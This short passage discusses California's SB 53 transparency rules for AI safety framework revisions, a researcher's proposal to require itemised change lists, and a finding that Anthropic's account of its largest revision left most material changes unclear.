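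The justification that SB 53 requires can be general and need not list each commitment the company has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, and the one that Zhu traced showed all five material changes. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up version of its largest revision, and its written account left 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision unclear or unmentioned.
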